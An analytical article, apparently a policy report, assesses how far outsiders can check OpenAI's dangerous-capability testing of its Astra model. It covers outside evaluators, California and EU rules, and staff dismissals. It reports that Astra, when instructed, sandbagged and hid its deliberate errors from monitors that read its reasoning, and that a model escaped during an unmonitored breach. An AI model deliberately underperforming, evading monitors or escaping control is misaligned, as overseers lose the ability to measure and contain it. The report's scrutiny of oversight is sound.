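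| Question | Biology | Cybersecurity | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which version did OpenAI test? | Partly | Absent | Absent |
| How often did it refuse? | Partly | Absent | Absent |
| Which settings and tools did it have? | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| How many attempts did it get? | Absent | Partly | Partly |
| Did OpenAI fine-tune it for the dangerous task? | Absent | Absent | Absent |
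| How long did testing take? | Absent | Partly | Absent |
| What score would have counted as a crossing? | Given | Absent | Absent |
| Did anyone outside repeat the tests? | Partly | Partly | Absent |

Outsiders can check the most in biology. For every biology test, OpenAI gives the score that would count as a warning, and for the tests of High capability it publishes enough for readers to work out how often Astra refused.

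Details about tools can also show that a model's equipment may have limited its score. In the test on the gene-therapy virus, where Astra came closest to a Critical mark, OpenAI gave it 5,000 labelled examples, Python, web search and a computer that ran on an ordinary processor. A serious laboratory would have graphics chips, which are much faster at training specialised prediction models. Astra might have scored higher with them, a possibility readers can raise only because OpenAI described the computer.

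The gaps in cybersecurity matter less than the table suggests, since OpenAI gave Astra the highest rating there anyway.

Self-improvement is the hardest area for outsiders to check, and the only one in which OpenAI rated Astra below High. Astra solved 32 of the 41 problems on the debugging test, which was below OpenAI's indicative threshold, but OpenAI doesn't state the threshold. Astra would have needed to solve one more problem to reach a threshold of 80%, or seven more to reach 95%.

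Outsiders can also check the change log for corrections. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the original tests wrongly. Those questions don't measure a dangerous ability, but the same kind of mistake could affect a test that does.

### Who else tested Astra

SecureBio came closest to repeating one of OpenAI's tests. It wrote the virology questions that OpenAI uses, and when it ran its own virology test on Astra, the model scored 57.8% with refusals excluded. OpenAI's figures give 60.2% when calculated the same way. Chance could easily produce this gap, even if both had tested the same checkpoint. The agreement is good evidence that OpenAI ran the test properly, but weaker evidence about Astra's maximum ability, because SecureBio also tested a version that refused some questions.

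Irregular ran its own hacking challenges in closed environments without public internet access. On the challenges that involved long, multi-step attacks, Astra solved nine out of ten at least once, and its average success rate was 59%. Seen separately, those two figures could give readers quite different impressions of the model.

The other outside results in the card mostly concern how Astra behaves and how easy it is to monitor. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read its chain of thought at scale for two of them. Apollo had no such access to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. UK AISI also had limited time and couldn't finish testing how well monitors would work when Astra acts as an agent. On long simulated hacking runs, UK AISI was missing up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning that it should have received.

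In August OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's hacking ability before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The card includes outside measurements of that ability from only one organisation, the private company Irregular. Government testers may have reported to OpenAI privately, but outsiders can't check those results.

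### What the law requires

The Preparedness Framework is a voluntary policy. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but OpenAI has named its Frontier Governance Framework, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as the document that meets this requirement.

Under section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, a large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with such a framework. Among other things, the developer must describe how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and manages the risks of using models internally. The developer chooses its own methods, and it could still comply if it described a weak way of testing and then followed it, since the Act has no rule about elicitation,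 testing versions of a model that don't refuse requests, or testing time.

When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved. Of the eight questions above, only the last comes close to being a legal requirement. The Act covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI's description of Astra's training doesn't give the number of operations used.

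The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, but excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI could therefore face a penalty if it falsely claimed to have tested a refusal-free model. Failing to test one probably wouldn't break the law, because OpenAI made that commitment in the Preparedness Framework, not in the framework the Act covers. A regulator might argue otherwise, since OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices.

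The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is much more specific about testing. Companies that sign the Code use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI has made its Irish subsidiary responsible for following it. Appendix 3.2 of the Code's safety chapter calls for state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities, including when the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). Examples include extra computation, scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning. Developers must at least match the elicitation that relevant attackers could manage.

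That requirement is close to the standard in version 2 of OpenAI's framework, but it's harder to dismiss as a statement of intent. Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, which is roughly the buffer Stein-Perlman asked for. Neither provision specifies a number, so a company could choose a very small margin and defend it as appropriate.

The Code generally requires independent outside evaluation too. It makes exceptions for a model that is similarly safe to one already assessed, and for a company that has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Evaluators must have adequate time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, in proportion to the risk and the method. Apollo's three days seem very short by that standard, though OpenAI could reply that Apollo was one of several evaluators. The governance framework is a public summary of a fuller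 document OpenAI keeps for EU purposes, so outsiders can't see exactly how the company interprets these duties.

Outsiders can compare the summary with a system card. In the governance framework, the second and third tiers for hacking and biology closely match the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels, so Astra's ratings in those areas carry over. The tiers for loss of control have no close match. A model reaches the second of these tiers if it does complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought.

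Astra may be near that tier, given how well it hid its sandbagging when OpenAI told it to. On questions about dangerous subjects, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. Monitors that could also see its actions did much better in some other tests, so whether Astra is near the tier is debatable. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and the card doesn't place Astra in one.

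### What outside researchers have proposed

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri, Daniell and colleagues) examines the wording of version 2. The researchers sorted its provisions by whether they demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action, and compared the risks it covers with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks. They found that OpenAI asks for only a small minority of those risks to be evaluated and that its chief executive can approve the release of very dangerous systems.

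The same kind of reading applies to version 2's soft wording on elicitation, which a poor test wouldn't clearly violate.

The policy's narrow coverage is a weak objection, since OpenAI deliberately limits it to a few extreme dangers and handles others elsewhere. Studying the wording also can't show what a company does. OpenAI paused some work on Astra before it was sure the model was Critical, although a determined reader of version 2 could probably have found a reason to continue. But the main point about guarantees seems right, because good conduct in August 2026 doesn't oblige OpenAI to behave the same way when a competitor is about to release a better model.

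In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin, Alaga, Nedungadi and colleagues proposed a standard for what developers should disclose when they test models for chemical and biological dangers. The group consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, non-profits and AI companies about what to include. Under the standard, developers should report why a test is relevant to a threat, how they built and scored it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model and human experts performed, and how they interpreted the results. For elicitation, they should identify the model version, state which safeguards were active and explain how they tried to get the best performance.

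OpenAI's reporting of Astra's biology results would rate well on human comparisons, because it describes the experts and what they scored. It would rate worse on elicitation, because it doesn't say which methods OpenAI used on each test or how much they helped.

A developer could satisfy a reporting standard by fully describing a low-effort test. That would still be an improvement, because readers could see how little effort went into it. Some details, such as a prompt that reliably gets past refusals, could help attackers, and a company might reasonably show them only to trusted evaluators. The larger limitation is that STREAM covers only chemistry and biology, so it wouldn't have required OpenAI to publish the missing threshold for self-improvement.

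### Whether OpenAI still has a Preparedness team

Outsiders also need to know who at OpenAI is responsible for the tests. OpenAI denies the Financial Times report that it disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson explaining that the company has research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement, who all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

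The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams, and OpenAI doesn't dispute this. The newspaper hasn't withdrawn its report. They disagree mainly about whether people who work in separate teams but report to the same executive still make up a Preparedness team.

The arrangement could improve the tests, because a cybersecurity researcher who works with others in the field may know about a better scaffold sooner than someone in a central testing group. But a central group can notice when one area uses weaker methods than another, and it is less likely to depend on the people whose model it is testing. OpenAI hasn't explained publicly who, apart from Jain and the Safety Advisory Group, now compares methods across areas.

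The question matters because OpenAI had just underestimated what a model could do. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave that as the reason no monitoring was running on the model, which escaped, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI's governance framework lists a "Head of Preparedness" among the people who can propose changes to it. If that post no longer exists, the framework needs an update, which outsiders may see in its public change log.

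### The October dismissals

Outside evaluators depend on a company's staff to explain how a model works and which methods the company has already tried. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the allegation involved sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI also said the misconduct went further than that.

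The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its models think. Balesni said he was told he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and denied leaking intellectual property. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the researchers' letter says that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

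On 9 October OpenAI replied at greater length, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). The company said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that it hadn't dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, including unpatched software flaws and its methods for removing refusals, and an employee could break the rules for handling them while doing useful safety work. But OpenAI hasn't published evidence of a breach, and if Korbak's account is accurate, he couldn't answer the accusation. Mowshowitz expects the dismissals, whatever the reason for them, to damage trust and discourage people from speaking.

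Capability testing could suffer if an engineer knows of a better scaffold but says nothing because they're unsure whether they may share it with an evaluator. California's Act wouldn't reassure that engineer much. It protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company, but evaluators such as METR aren't among the recipients it lists.

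Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI said that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, would announce details within weeks and remained committed to embedding assessors in its work. Outsiders would learn more from the contract terms than from the announcement, especially how long the assessors get, whether they receive versions of the models that don't refuse requests, which staff they can question and whether they can publish their findings without OpenAI's approval.
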